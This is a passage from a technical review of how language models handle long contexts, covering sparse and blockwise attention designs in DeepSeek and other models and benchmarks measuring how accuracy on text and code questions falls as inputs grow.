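| Finding an earlier answer in a long conversation | 40.9 | 36.9 |
| Using tools over many turns | 27.4 | 22.4 |

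Both versions had the same design, window and amount of training, so the gains of about 2.5 to 5 points come from the training text. The comparison doesn't prove that they come from the cross-repository code, because the researchers replaced the whole mixture instead of only the OctoLong part. Books made up 30% of the ProLong mixture but less than 10% of the OctoLong mixture. The OctoLong mixture also contained more mathematics, academic papers and examples of agents at work, and the agent examples could explain some of the gain in tool use. An experiment that replaced only the OctoLong part, which was 12% of the mixture, would show whether the cross-repository code caused the gains.

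Another ablation skipped averaging the trained weights with those of the original model. Scores fell by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the long-code tests and by 3.1 points on short programming problems, so averaging seems mainly to preserve what the model could already do. The experiments stop at models of 14 billion parameters and contexts of 128,000 tokens, well below the leading models, and don't include reinforcement learning, which could change the size of the benefit.

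### Exact attention in blocks

Attention over long inputs also needs a lot of memory. For 131,072 tokens, a  complete table of attention scores has about 17 billion entries. At two bytes each, the table takes up 34 gigabytes for every head in every layer.

FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, avoids storing this table. As Ghosh and Gupta explain, it divides the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory. It calculates the scores one block at a time and adds each block's contribution to running totals. These totals let it normalise the weights correctly at the end, so the output is the same as for ordinary attention, apart from rounding. The method saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

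Stallone and colleagues used this method up to 64,000 tokens. For 128,000, they used Ring Attention, which spreads one long text over several chips. Every token could still attend to every earlier one, so reaching 128,000 tokens required better engineering and suitable training but no change to what attention computes.

### Sparse attention in DeepSeek's models

At a million tokens, comparing every pair becomes very expensive even with efficient software. Sparse attention reduces the cost by having each token consult only a selected few of the others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an unusually clean test of this idea, because sparse attention was the only change to the design of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. For each new token, the model works in three steps:

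1. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t, using its own short queries and keys: I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ). Here wⱼ is the weight of each indexer head, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. The model selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. It applies ordinary attention to those tokens and ignores the rest.

At the end of a 128,000-token input, the main attention calculation now covers 64 times fewer tokens. The indexer needs little compute to score each token, but it still has to score all the preceding ones. *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer's computation therefore grows with the square of the input length and becomes a substantial part of the total on long inputs.

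The engineers first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the existing attention weights. They then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens. Tests showed no substantial loss on short or long tasks. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher than its predecessor. It had received much more training, however, which could have masked a small loss from sparse attention. Even so, the result suggests that most of the comparisons in full attention contributed little.

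Selection could also reduce dilution. A relevant token needs a margin of about 11.8 to get half the attention weight when it competes with 128,000 tokens, but only 7.6 when it competes with 2,048. However, the selection may miss the relevant token, which then has no direct influence at that layer. In a repository with many near-identical functions, tokens from the wrong `convert` could be selected instead.

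Nous Research's *Lighthouse Attention* applies selection only during training. A 530-million-parameter model trained mostly with sparse attention, then briefly with ordinary attention, matched or beat models trained with ordinary attention throughout on the same number of tokens. With texts of 98,000 tokens, the sparse stage ran up to 1.7 times as fast overall as training with ordinary attention. The model was small, but the result suggests that a network can learn to use ordinary attention even when most of its training uses sparse attention.

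### From 128,000 tokens to a million

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the approach to a million tokens by also compressing the stored keys and values. Most of its layers alternate between two kinds of attention. The first merges every four tokens into one entry, then uses an indexer to select which entries to attend to. When the window is full, the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, selects 1,024 of about 250,000 entries. The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

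An entry that covers 128 tokens has to summarise 6 to 13 lines of code. The entry may be able to record that a passage deals with currency, but it probably can't preserve the exact default in every function. The model would have to get such details from the lightly compressed layers.

With a million tokens in the window, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token that DeepSeek-V3.2 would need, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the memory. DeepSeek trained both models on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and a million, and introduced sparse attention at 64,000. It also put particular effort into collecting long documents. Because so much changed at once, the scores don't isolate the effect of sparse attention. Retrieval stayed steady up to 128,000 tokens but declined visibly beyond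 that.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) continues this line with a hierarchical indexer, presumably to avoid scoring every entry one by one.

Some companies advertise much longer windows. SubQ says it trained its SubQ-1.1-Small model on texts of up to two million tokens and ran "exploratory" tests at up to twelve million. SubQ's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) describes an attention method whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. SubQ's *We build frontier models* puts the computation for two million tokens at 7.8 petaFLOPs (quadrillions of calculations), compared with 1,008 for "frontier models" with full attention.

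These figures come from the seller, and the algorithm is proprietary. The comparison also favors the product, because DeepSeek's models already avoid full attention. Using less compute doesn't show that the method is accurate. A method whose compute grows only in proportion to length can't compare every pair of tokens, so its accuracy depends on how often it skips a token needed for the answer.

### Design, cost or training text

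Recurrent networks were limited by design because their memory had a fixed size. In the Granite experiment, new rotary settings and a small amount of extra training extended the context windows of existing transformers from 2,000 or 4,000 tokens to 128,000. This suggests that the old windows were set by the length of text engineers had chosen to pay for in training, which the position encoding then made hard to exceed.

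The amount of computation matters more as the window grows. Granite reached 128,000 tokens with full attention, but DeepSeek changed the attention calculation to make a million tokens practical. Results from DeepSeek-V3.2 suggest that engineers can remove much of the computation with little loss of quality.

The effect of the shortage of text with real long-range links is harder to assess. Changing the training mixture improved the OctoLong model by a few points, but both mixtures already contained plenty of code and long documents, so the comparison measures only the gain from better text, not how a model would do without any such text. Model size had a much larger effect. With the same training text and window, the score for tracing calls through a repository rose from 6.0 at 0.6 billion parameters to 45.9 at 14 billion. Much of the apparent difficulty with distant code may therefore come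 from a poor understanding of code in general.

Paul and colleagues also tested UltraLong, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Nvidia extended from 128,000 tokens to about a million. On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, it traced calls about as well as the original (23.1 compared with 22.8), but its score on questions about a repository fell from 51.8 to 35.4. These tests couldn't show any benefit on longer inputs. The extension did not improve the model's use of text that already fitted in the original window, and may have made it worse.

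## Tests that vary the length of ordinary text

Researchers measure a model's effective context by keeping a question and its answer fixed, adding irrelevant text and recording how the score changes. Since only the added text changes, any fall in the score must come from it.

Many long tasks do not keep difficulty constant as the input grows. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells retrieval software, gives Graphwalks as an example. In this OpenAI test, a model traces routes through a network of links. A longer input means a larger network, so a lower score could come from the length or from the extra work.

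The best-known controlled test is needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The model must answer a question using one sentence hidden in a long run of Paul Graham's essays. The question usually shares words with the sentence, so the task is close to an ordinary text search, and recent models get nearly perfect scores. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) varied the position of the relevant passage and found that models did worst when it was near the middle. RULER (2024) added harder tasks. It has 13 tasks in four groups: search, following chains of references, combining information from the whole text, and answering questions (Mai and Attia, *HELM Long Context*, 2025).

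By 2025, the weakness in the middle had largely disappeared from simple searches. Chroma placed its hidden sentences at 11 depths and found no notable difference in performance. Position still mattered when models had to copy thousands of repeated words with one odd word among them. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the start.

### When the model has already found the evidence

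A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find the relevant text, or because it finds the text but doesn't use it properly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with Graham's essays. They used four tasks:

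- **Variable sums.** The evidence gives the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three.
- **GSM8K.** The evidence is a school mathematics problem with worked steps.
- **MMLU.** The model answers a multiple-choice question with four options.
- **HumanEval.** The model writes a function from its first line and a description.

In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A single difference counted as a failure. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, two small open models, with no filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays.

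| Model | Task | Correct, no filler | Correct, 30,000 tokens | Recited exactly, no filler | Recited exactly, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Variable sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama | GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama | MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama | HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| Mistral | Variable sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
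| Mistral | GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 84.6% |
| Mistral | MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 97.4% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | HumanEval | 34.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 91.0% |

Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9% to 85%. The larger figure is a drop of 85 percentage points, from 96% to 11%, in Llama's score on variable sums.

Recitation also got worse in several rows, so those rows don't fully separate failing to find the text from failing to use it. The clearest cases are Llama on MMLU, where recitation stayed at 97% but accuracy fell by 24 points, and Mistral on variable sums, where it recited 99% of the problems but solved only 2%. Much of the drop came at short input lengths. Llama had already lost 59 points on variable sums at 7,500 tokens, less than 6% of its 128,000-token window.

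In one such failure, the problem sets x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 to x2 + 46. Given the problem alone, the model correctly answered 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it repeated all three facts and calculated that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and couldn't solve the problem.

### Blank and masked filler

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried filler with no content. In one version they replaced the essays with spaces. In another they masked the filler, so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, which stayed just as far apart. In a third they put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence came directly before the question. The next table gives the loss in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of filler.

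| Model | Task | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked filler between | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Variable sums | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama | MMLU | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Llama | HumanEval | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral | Variable sums | 66 | 28 | 34 | 17 |
| Mistral | GSM8K | 34 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Mistral | MMLU | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
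| Mistral | HumanEval | 35 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

Distracting content explains only part of the loss. Llama lost an average of 42 points with essays and 27 with spaces, and Mistral lost 39 and 21. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the average losses to 16 and 11 points.

Du and colleagues conclude that input length does harm by itself. That is probably too strong, because no version of their test removes both the competing tokens and the distance between evidence and question. Masking the filler leaves the distance unchanged, and when spaces are placed before the evidence instead, they still take some attention. Rotary position encoding responds only to the distance between tokens, so masking the filler and also putting it before the evidence should give Llama the same calculation as the short prompt, with no loss.

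Longer inputs seem to hurt performance by increasing distance and by adding tokens that compete for attention. The masked test is good evidence for the effect of distance. Du and colleagues link this effect to the rarity of long distances in training, the explanation that An and colleagues tested. If that is right, better training should reduce the problem.

Larger models gave similar results. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every variable sum. On the other three tasks, GPT-4o lost 1 to 7 points. Gemini lost 2 points on HumanEval and 4 on MMLU but gained 6 on GSM8K. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, which fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model was probably refusing to answer or using the wrong format.

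The results for the two small models also call for caution because Du and colleagues ran every experiment only once, and 30,000 tokens of filler nearly filled Mistral's 32,000-token window. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can recite a text and still fail to use it, but weak evidence about how much current models lose.

In the same paper, Du and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model recites the relevant text, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without filler, reciting still raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is probably unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on one of RULER's question-answering tasks. The method works only if the model can find the right text. The small models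 often couldn't, so Du and colleagues left them out of the RULER test.

### Questions that don't match the answer's wording

Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks where finding the text was the harder part. All of them got worse as the input grew, but how quickly depended on the wording of the question and the surrounding text.

For each question, the researchers wrote eight sentences to hide in the text, each answering it in words more or less similar to the question's. In a short input, the better models could match even the least similar sentences to the question. As the input grew longer, they lost accuracy faster on those than on close matches. An earlier test, NoLiMa, has a more extreme example. The model must identify which character has been to Helsinki, but the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To find the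 answer, the model has to use the fact that the museum is in Helsinki.

Questions about code often share no words with the code that answers them. For example, someone investigating the billing fault might ask why a customer paid a cent less this month, when the relevant code is `rounding="half_even"`.

Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice to write every day, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer inputs. Attention dilution would predict this. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong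 one.

All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when they left them in their original order. Chroma doesn't have an explanation for this result, which is surprising because one might expect a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay.

Its most practical test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The researchers compared full histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens containing only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extracts. Turning on a reasoning mode raised both scores but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days there were between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. It wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates.

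This is also the result most favorable to a company that sells retrieval software. The extracts came from the dataset's labels and manual editing, so the comparison measures the benefit of perfect retrieval. A real search would miss some relevant passages and include some distractors, so the gain would be smaller.

### Eight requests for the same thing

MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can pick the right passage from several that match a request almost equally well. Google introduced the task in 2024, and OpenAI published its own version in 2025. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks a model to write short pieces. For example, the user might ask for a poem about otters eight times, at widely separated points, and get a different poem each time. Hundreds of requests for essays, stories and poems on other subjects come in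 between. At the end, the model being tested has to reproduce the fifth otter poem.

A search for "otters" would find all eight, but the model also has to work out which request came fifth and copy the reply to it. In code, the closest equivalent is a long session in which an agent has edited the same function eight times and needs the fifth version.

OpenAI reports the following scores on MRCR v2, the current version, with eight matching requests.

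| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

On the longest inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 26.2 points short of a perfect score, while GPT-6 Astra fell 3.7 points short. From the shorter range to the longer one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped by 18 points and GPT-6 Astra's by less than 4. These are the best scores at any reasoning setting, so a programmer using a cheaper setting might get worse results.

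GPT-6 Astra's results have therefore made one of the main findings of 2025 out of date. Leading models that year became unreliable when they had to pick one passage from several near matches in a long input, and Chroma saw this at lengths well below a million tokens. The MRCR scores have less bearing on the other declines. The matching requests use nearly the same words as the final question, so the test doesn't cover questions like the one about Helsinki. The model also only has to copy what it finds, whereas the small models in the experiment by Du and colleagues could copy the evidence and still fail to solve the problem.

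### Finding one item and checking them all

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) keeps the length roughly constant and varies the difficulty of the question instead. The model gets a list of random letter strings, or "words", about 128,000 tokens long in total, and has to find five consecutive words that meet a condition. In the easier version, each word must contain particular letters. In the harder version, the five words must be in alphabetical order, so the model has to compare each word with the next.

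They then changed the question or the list. In one version, the model had to find the longest alphabetical run instead of a run of five. Other versions added near misses, such as eight runs that would be in order if two words in the middle changed places. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
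| Find a run that fits the letter patterns | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Find every such run (there is only one) | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| The same, with many words that fit one pattern | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Find an alphabetical run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find a run of five, with eight near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same near misses, grouped around the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

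Opus's 87 is too low, because all its failures on that task were refusals to answer.

Asking for the longest run made the task much harder. A search for a run of five can stop at the first one, but finding the longest run requires checking the whole list and keeping track of the longest run so far. In the billing example, finding the converter's default is like finding a run of five, and listing every invoice it affects is like finding the longest run.

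Scattering the near misses lowered scores the most, but grouping them around the answer restored the scores or raised them above the level with no near misses. Dilution alone can't explain this, since the number of near misses was the same. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster makes one region of the list stand out, so the model can compare the candidates there carefully.

The collapse may also depend on the use of random strings. When the test used words from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus's score only from 61% to 49%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%. Those documents were up to 365,000 tokens long, so greater length did not make the near misses more harmful.

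The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, and running out was the main cause of failure. When Jain and Velingker raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score for finding an alphabetical run rose from 62% to 92%. But when they gave Opus 64,000 tokens for five problems on which it had run out, it either ran out again or wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer. The open models sometimes found the right place, then expressed doubt and repeated the same line over and over.

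With the larger output limit, the researchers also tried a list of 60,000 short words in place of the usual 26,000 longer ones. Both lists were 128,000 tokens long, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% with the short words. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much work an input requires. One repository could be much harder than another of the same length if it has many more functions to check.

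These results are useful mainly for showing which questions become hard when a model has to answer by reading alone. They don't show the current limit, because the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra. A model with tools could also find the longest alphabetical run with a few lines of Python.

### Beyond a million tokens

Some companies now offer windows much larger than a million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens. The model scores 84.5% on AA-LCR and 68% on LongBench v2, two tests that require more reasoning about documents. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the order of the scores fits Jain and Velingker's results, in which finding a passage was easier than working with many passages. RULER also mixes simple searches with harder tasks, so its average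 can conceal low scores on the harder ones.

Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds AI research tools, has a model called Fern with a window of up to 10 million tokens. A Chinese news report on its launch, 杨 (2026), *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发*, equates this with nearly 500,000 lines of code, or about 20 tokens a line. Mirendil used RULER as a basic check that the long window worked, and planned to publish fuller results. Such a check is enough to show that a model can find text across its window, but not that it could trace a fault through half a million lines of code.

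### From essays to code

Most of these tests use essays, chat histories or random strings, and results with code could be better or worse. Code uses exact names, so a model can match `convert` in one file to the same string in another. But a repository may contain dozens of near-identical functions, and a question about what a program does may not include any of their names.

Chroma's own results show that a finding from one kind of text may not hold for another. When the haystack was Graham's essays, models found a hidden sentence more easily if it was about a different subject than the essays. When the haystack was academic papers, the sentence's subject made almost no difference. Because it had only two kinds of text to compare, Chroma drew no general conclusion.

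Latent List is the closest to programming of the earlier tests that Chroma reviews. A model has to work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a Python list, while the researchers lengthen the input with other statements that don't change the result. Print statements hurt performance less than pairs of list operations that cancelled each other out. A model can ignore a print statement, but it has to trace the list operations to determine that they don't matter. Much of the irrelevant code in a real repository also has to be traced before a model can rule it out.

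Another test, AbsenceBench, tests whether models notice that a piece of text is missing, and here too they do worse as the input grows. The billing fault is this kind of problem, because the rounding rule is missing and the billing line contains no word for a model to search for or attend to.

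## Tests that put large amounts of code in the prompt

A model can give a wrong answer about code even when its prompt contains every line it needs. It may fail to find the relevant lines or follow the links between them, or it may understand the code and still write a faulty change. Benchmarks built from real repositories usually combine these failures in one score. Tests that use artificial code separate them better, because researchers can decide how the lines are linked.

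### Chains of planted functions

Assogba and Ren (2025), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, hid short chains of functions among unrelated Python code. A three-step chain looks like this, except that in the tests other code separates the functions:

```
def qplw_447193_vdt():
    return "mzkrtowbha"

def hdnr_820361_xes():
    return qplw_447193_vdt()

def tuwk_195628_koj():
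    return hdnr_820361_xes()

assert tuwk_195628_koj() == "
```

To complete the last line, the model must trace the calls from `tuwk_195628_koj` back to the function that returns the string. In the one-step version, the function in the assertion returns the string directly. In the hardest version, it joins the strings returned by two other functions. All the names and strings are random, so a model can't answer from memory.

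Assogba and Ren tested six open models with 1 to 15.5 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on prompts of 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Besides the chain of planted functions, the prompts contained ordinary short functions and up to five decoys with the same form as the planted ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's three attempts was right.

In 8,000-token prompts, six of the eight models scored above 98% on the one-step version, which required finding a single function. Three-step chains were harder, mainly when the prompt contained decoys.

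| Model | No decoys, 8,000 tokens | One decoy, 8,000 tokens | Five decoys, 8,000 tokens | Five decoys, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 7 billion parameters | 88.0% | 77.1% | 33.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion | 99.3% | 90.0% | 47.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.5% | 82.3% | 52.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 95.3% |

Without decoys, three of these models followed nearly every chain through 8,000 tokens of code. Adding five decoys halved the scores of two of them without making the prompt longer, as the theory of dilution predicts. With decoys, all four models did worse at 8,000 tokens than at 2,000, so length still mattered.

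Accuracy also usually fell when a function came before the one it calls, the reverse of the order in the example above. Assogba and Ren describe the loss as up to twofold, but in some cases it was larger. On two-step chains with 4,000 tokens and five decoys, for example, StarCoderBase's score fell from 87.2% to 34.1%. GPT-4o's largest drop was from 96.2% to 83.9%, at 8,000 tokens.

Assogba and Ren suspect this happens because these models attend only to earlier tokens, but they didn't test it. If the definition comes first, a model can look up the string as soon as it processes the call. If the definition comes later, the model may have to do all the lookups from the end of the prompt. One-way attention doesn't explain why, on three-step chains, placing one call before its definition sometimes raised the score. If `billing.py` calls a function defined in `converter.py`, a tool that joins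 files alphabetically would put the call first, which is usually the harder order.

Two models, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, failed for a different reason. Like LongCoder, they use sliding-window attention; their window is 4,096 tokens. In 8,000-token prompts, both failed even the one-step task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens from the end. Mistral's developers put its theoretical reach across all its layers at 131,000 tokens, but in this test it could not recall a random ten-letter string from beyond its window. When the researchers widened Mistral's window to 8,192 tokens, accuracy still declined with distance but no longer fell to zero.

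The researchers then added a comment above every function, listing the functions it calls and those that call it. Average accuracy across the models rose from 46.9% to 76.8% on three-step chains and from 23.3% to 36.4% on the task with two strings. The largest gains were about threefold. Most of the improvement on three-step chains came from the callers' names, which on their own raised the score to 72.9%. The names of the called functions alone raised it only to 47.8%.

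These comments listed the whole chain, so the name used in the assertion appeared directly above the function that returned the string. That probably reduced three lookups to one. Comments that named only the next function in the chain also helped, but less. An ordinary program can generate such comments from a call graph, so this is an easy remedy if it also works on real code. Assogba and Ren tested it only on artificial functions, and with models that had to answer immediately instead of writing out each step.

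### Copying code and working out what it does

In a test built on a chain of calls, the answer is a string the model can copy, but most questions about code also require the model to work out what the code does. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested copying and understanding separately in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They placed one Python function among 20 to 80 unrelated ones, or roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of code, and tried it in 11 different positions. Ten models had to copy the function, copy a single line of it, or predict its output.

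For the last task they created SemTrace, a set of functions like this invented one:

```
def f(x):
    out = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    out[2] = x + 17
    out[0] = x - 52
    out[3] = x + 90
    out[1] = x - 8
    return out
```

For an input of 60, the answer is [8, 52, 77, 150]. The real functions have 4 to 10 such assignments, each with a random number from −100 to 99. A model can't guess the result from general knowledge of programming, as it might for a sorting function. No assignment depends on another, so each wrong number in the answer comes from one line the model missed or misused.

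Most models could copy the whole function from any position. They were less reliable at copying a single line, and accuracy fell by up to 36% when the prompt contained 80 other functions. Predicting the function's output was hardest, and two of the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored almost zero even with only 20 other functions. The larger models did well when the function was near the start or end of the prompt, but all except GPT-4.1 did much worse when it was in the middle or later half. Their average loss reached 54 percentage points.

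GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect at every position. Štorek and colleagues suspected that it had memorised sums of two-digit numbers and so had little to do except find the lines. When they repeated the test with larger numbers, the weakness in the middle returned. With four-digit numbers, accuracy varied by up to 31 points depending on position. The arithmetic is equally hard wherever the function is, so its difficulty alone can't explain the variation. Distance seems to reduce accuracy more when the model also has to calculate, which fits the earlier finding that models can recite a problem and still fail to solve it.

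As the function moved towards the middle of the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B more often answered with an unfinished calculation, such as 81 − 43 instead of 38. In these cases, it had found the right line but failed to do the calculation.

The two abilities had little relation across models. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B copied single lines reliably but did much worse on SemTrace when the function was deep in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B was relatively steady on SemTrace but weak at copying lines. A good score on a search test is therefore poor evidence that a model can use the code it finds.

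Ordinary test functions can hide this weakness. When the researchers removed half the lines from functions in CruxEval, a common test of predicting functions' inputs and outputs, accuracy fell by only 44% for inputs and 60% for outputs. The models were evidently guessing much of the behaviour from the lines that remained. Štorek and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and writing out each sum would probably make SemTrace much easier.

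### Questions about whole repositories

The tests with planted chains stop at 8,000 tokens and SemTrace at roughly 16,000, a small fraction of a modern context window. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) uses real Python repositories in prompts of up to a million tokens. One half has 443 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4 wrote from GitHub discussions about how a project's code behaves. The prompt contains the whole repository, with files in alphabetical order, then the question and four options. The researchers discarded questions that GPT-4 could answer without the code. They also checked 54 of the remaining questions by hand and judged that 52 required a close look at the repository.

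The table gives the percentage of correct answers by prompt length in tokens. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Prompt length | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 61.9 | 65.5 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| 64,000 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| 128,000 | 68.5 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| 256,000 | 63.1 | 66.6 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
| 512,000 | 70.2 | – | 68.1 | 78.7 |
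| 1 million | 40.0 | – | 69.8 | 80.0 |

Scores do not fall steadily as prompts get longer, although Qwen's drops sharply at a million tokens. GPT-4.1 scored best on the longest prompts. But each length uses different repositories and questions, so a change in score could come from the questions instead of the length. There are also only 50 questions at a million tokens, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±11 points.

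How code is divided into files may also matter. When Rando and colleagues split each group of repositories by average file length, Gemini 2 Flash did better on those with longer files in five of the six groups. They had expected the opposite. Perhaps related code is easier to use when it is in one file, but the groups are small and may differ in other ways.

In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) checked how much these scores depend on the answer options. They shuffled the options, then removed them and had another model judge the free-form answers. They also added questions about Java and COBOL, an old language still common in finance and government. One set of COBOL questions covers the code that calculates Medicare hospital payments.

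| Code and model | Answer options | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shown | 80.5% | 79.3% | – | – |
| Python, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Removed | 42.5% | 46.7% | – | – |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown | 77.0% | 76.1% | 76.6% | – |
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Removed | 53.1% | 54.3% | 44.7% | – |
| Medicare COBOL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown | 98.4% | 98.6% | 94.0% | – |
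| Medicare COBOL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Removed | 62.3% | 57.1% | 32.0% | – |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shown | 78.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Java, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Removed | 64.0% | 73.7% | 55.3% | 53.5% |

Maharaj and colleagues report that removing the answer options lowers scores on the Python questions by 15 to 35 points. Lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score with four options is k + (1 − k)/4. A model that scores 77% would therefore know about 69% of the answers, still far above the 53.1% Gemini scored without options. A model can also use the code to rule out wrong options, and some questions may be too vague to answer without the options.

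The loss is already large at 32,000 tokens, so length isn't the main cause. But the answer options may hide an effect of length. Between 32,000 and 512,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores barely changed with the options but fell in all three languages without them. The Java questions are the best evidence here because they are the same at every length. Even so, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than three points on them between 32,000 and a million tokens without options, so the decline isn't universal.

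The paper also attributes substantial drops to shuffling the options, but its results don't support this. It gives no unshuffled scores for comparison, and Rando and colleagues had already placed the right answer at random. At all five lengths, Gemini 2.5 Pro's shuffled scores on the Python questions are higher than those Rando and colleagues published.

Large repositories with suitable questions are scarce. The million-token questions in *LongCodeBench* come from only nine repositories. *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the shortage by using 1,000 projects that language models wrote in ten programming languages. Its 8,000 tasks range from 10,000 to a million tokens and include security reviews and changes across many files. Code that a model wrote in one go lacks the old workarounds and inconsistent habits of a project that many people have edited for years, so a good score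 may not carry over to real repositories. Difficulty also rises with length, from "easy" tasks of up to 100,000 tokens to "expert" tasks of at least 500,000, so lower scores on longer prompts can't be attributed to length alone.

### Predicting the result of a test

Another way to check understanding is to hide the expected value in one of a project's own tests and have the model work it out. The answer is exact, and the model doesn't need to write any code. *RepoReasoner* does this with 858 tests from 14 Python projects. In one test, from a climate-modelling library, the model must give the dimensions of a temperature grid, which depend on definitions in several files.

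The researchers recorded which files ran during each test and put exactly those files in the prompt, up to 10,000 tokens, so that no search was needed. DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, still gave the right value on its first attempt only 69.1% of the time. Its score was 58.5% when a keyword search chose the files. Imperfect search therefore lowered its score by about 11 points, but it failed about 31% of the time even when given the right files. Extending the search results to 30,000 tokens barely changed DeepSeek-R1's score, while the other models gained up to four points or lost up to three.

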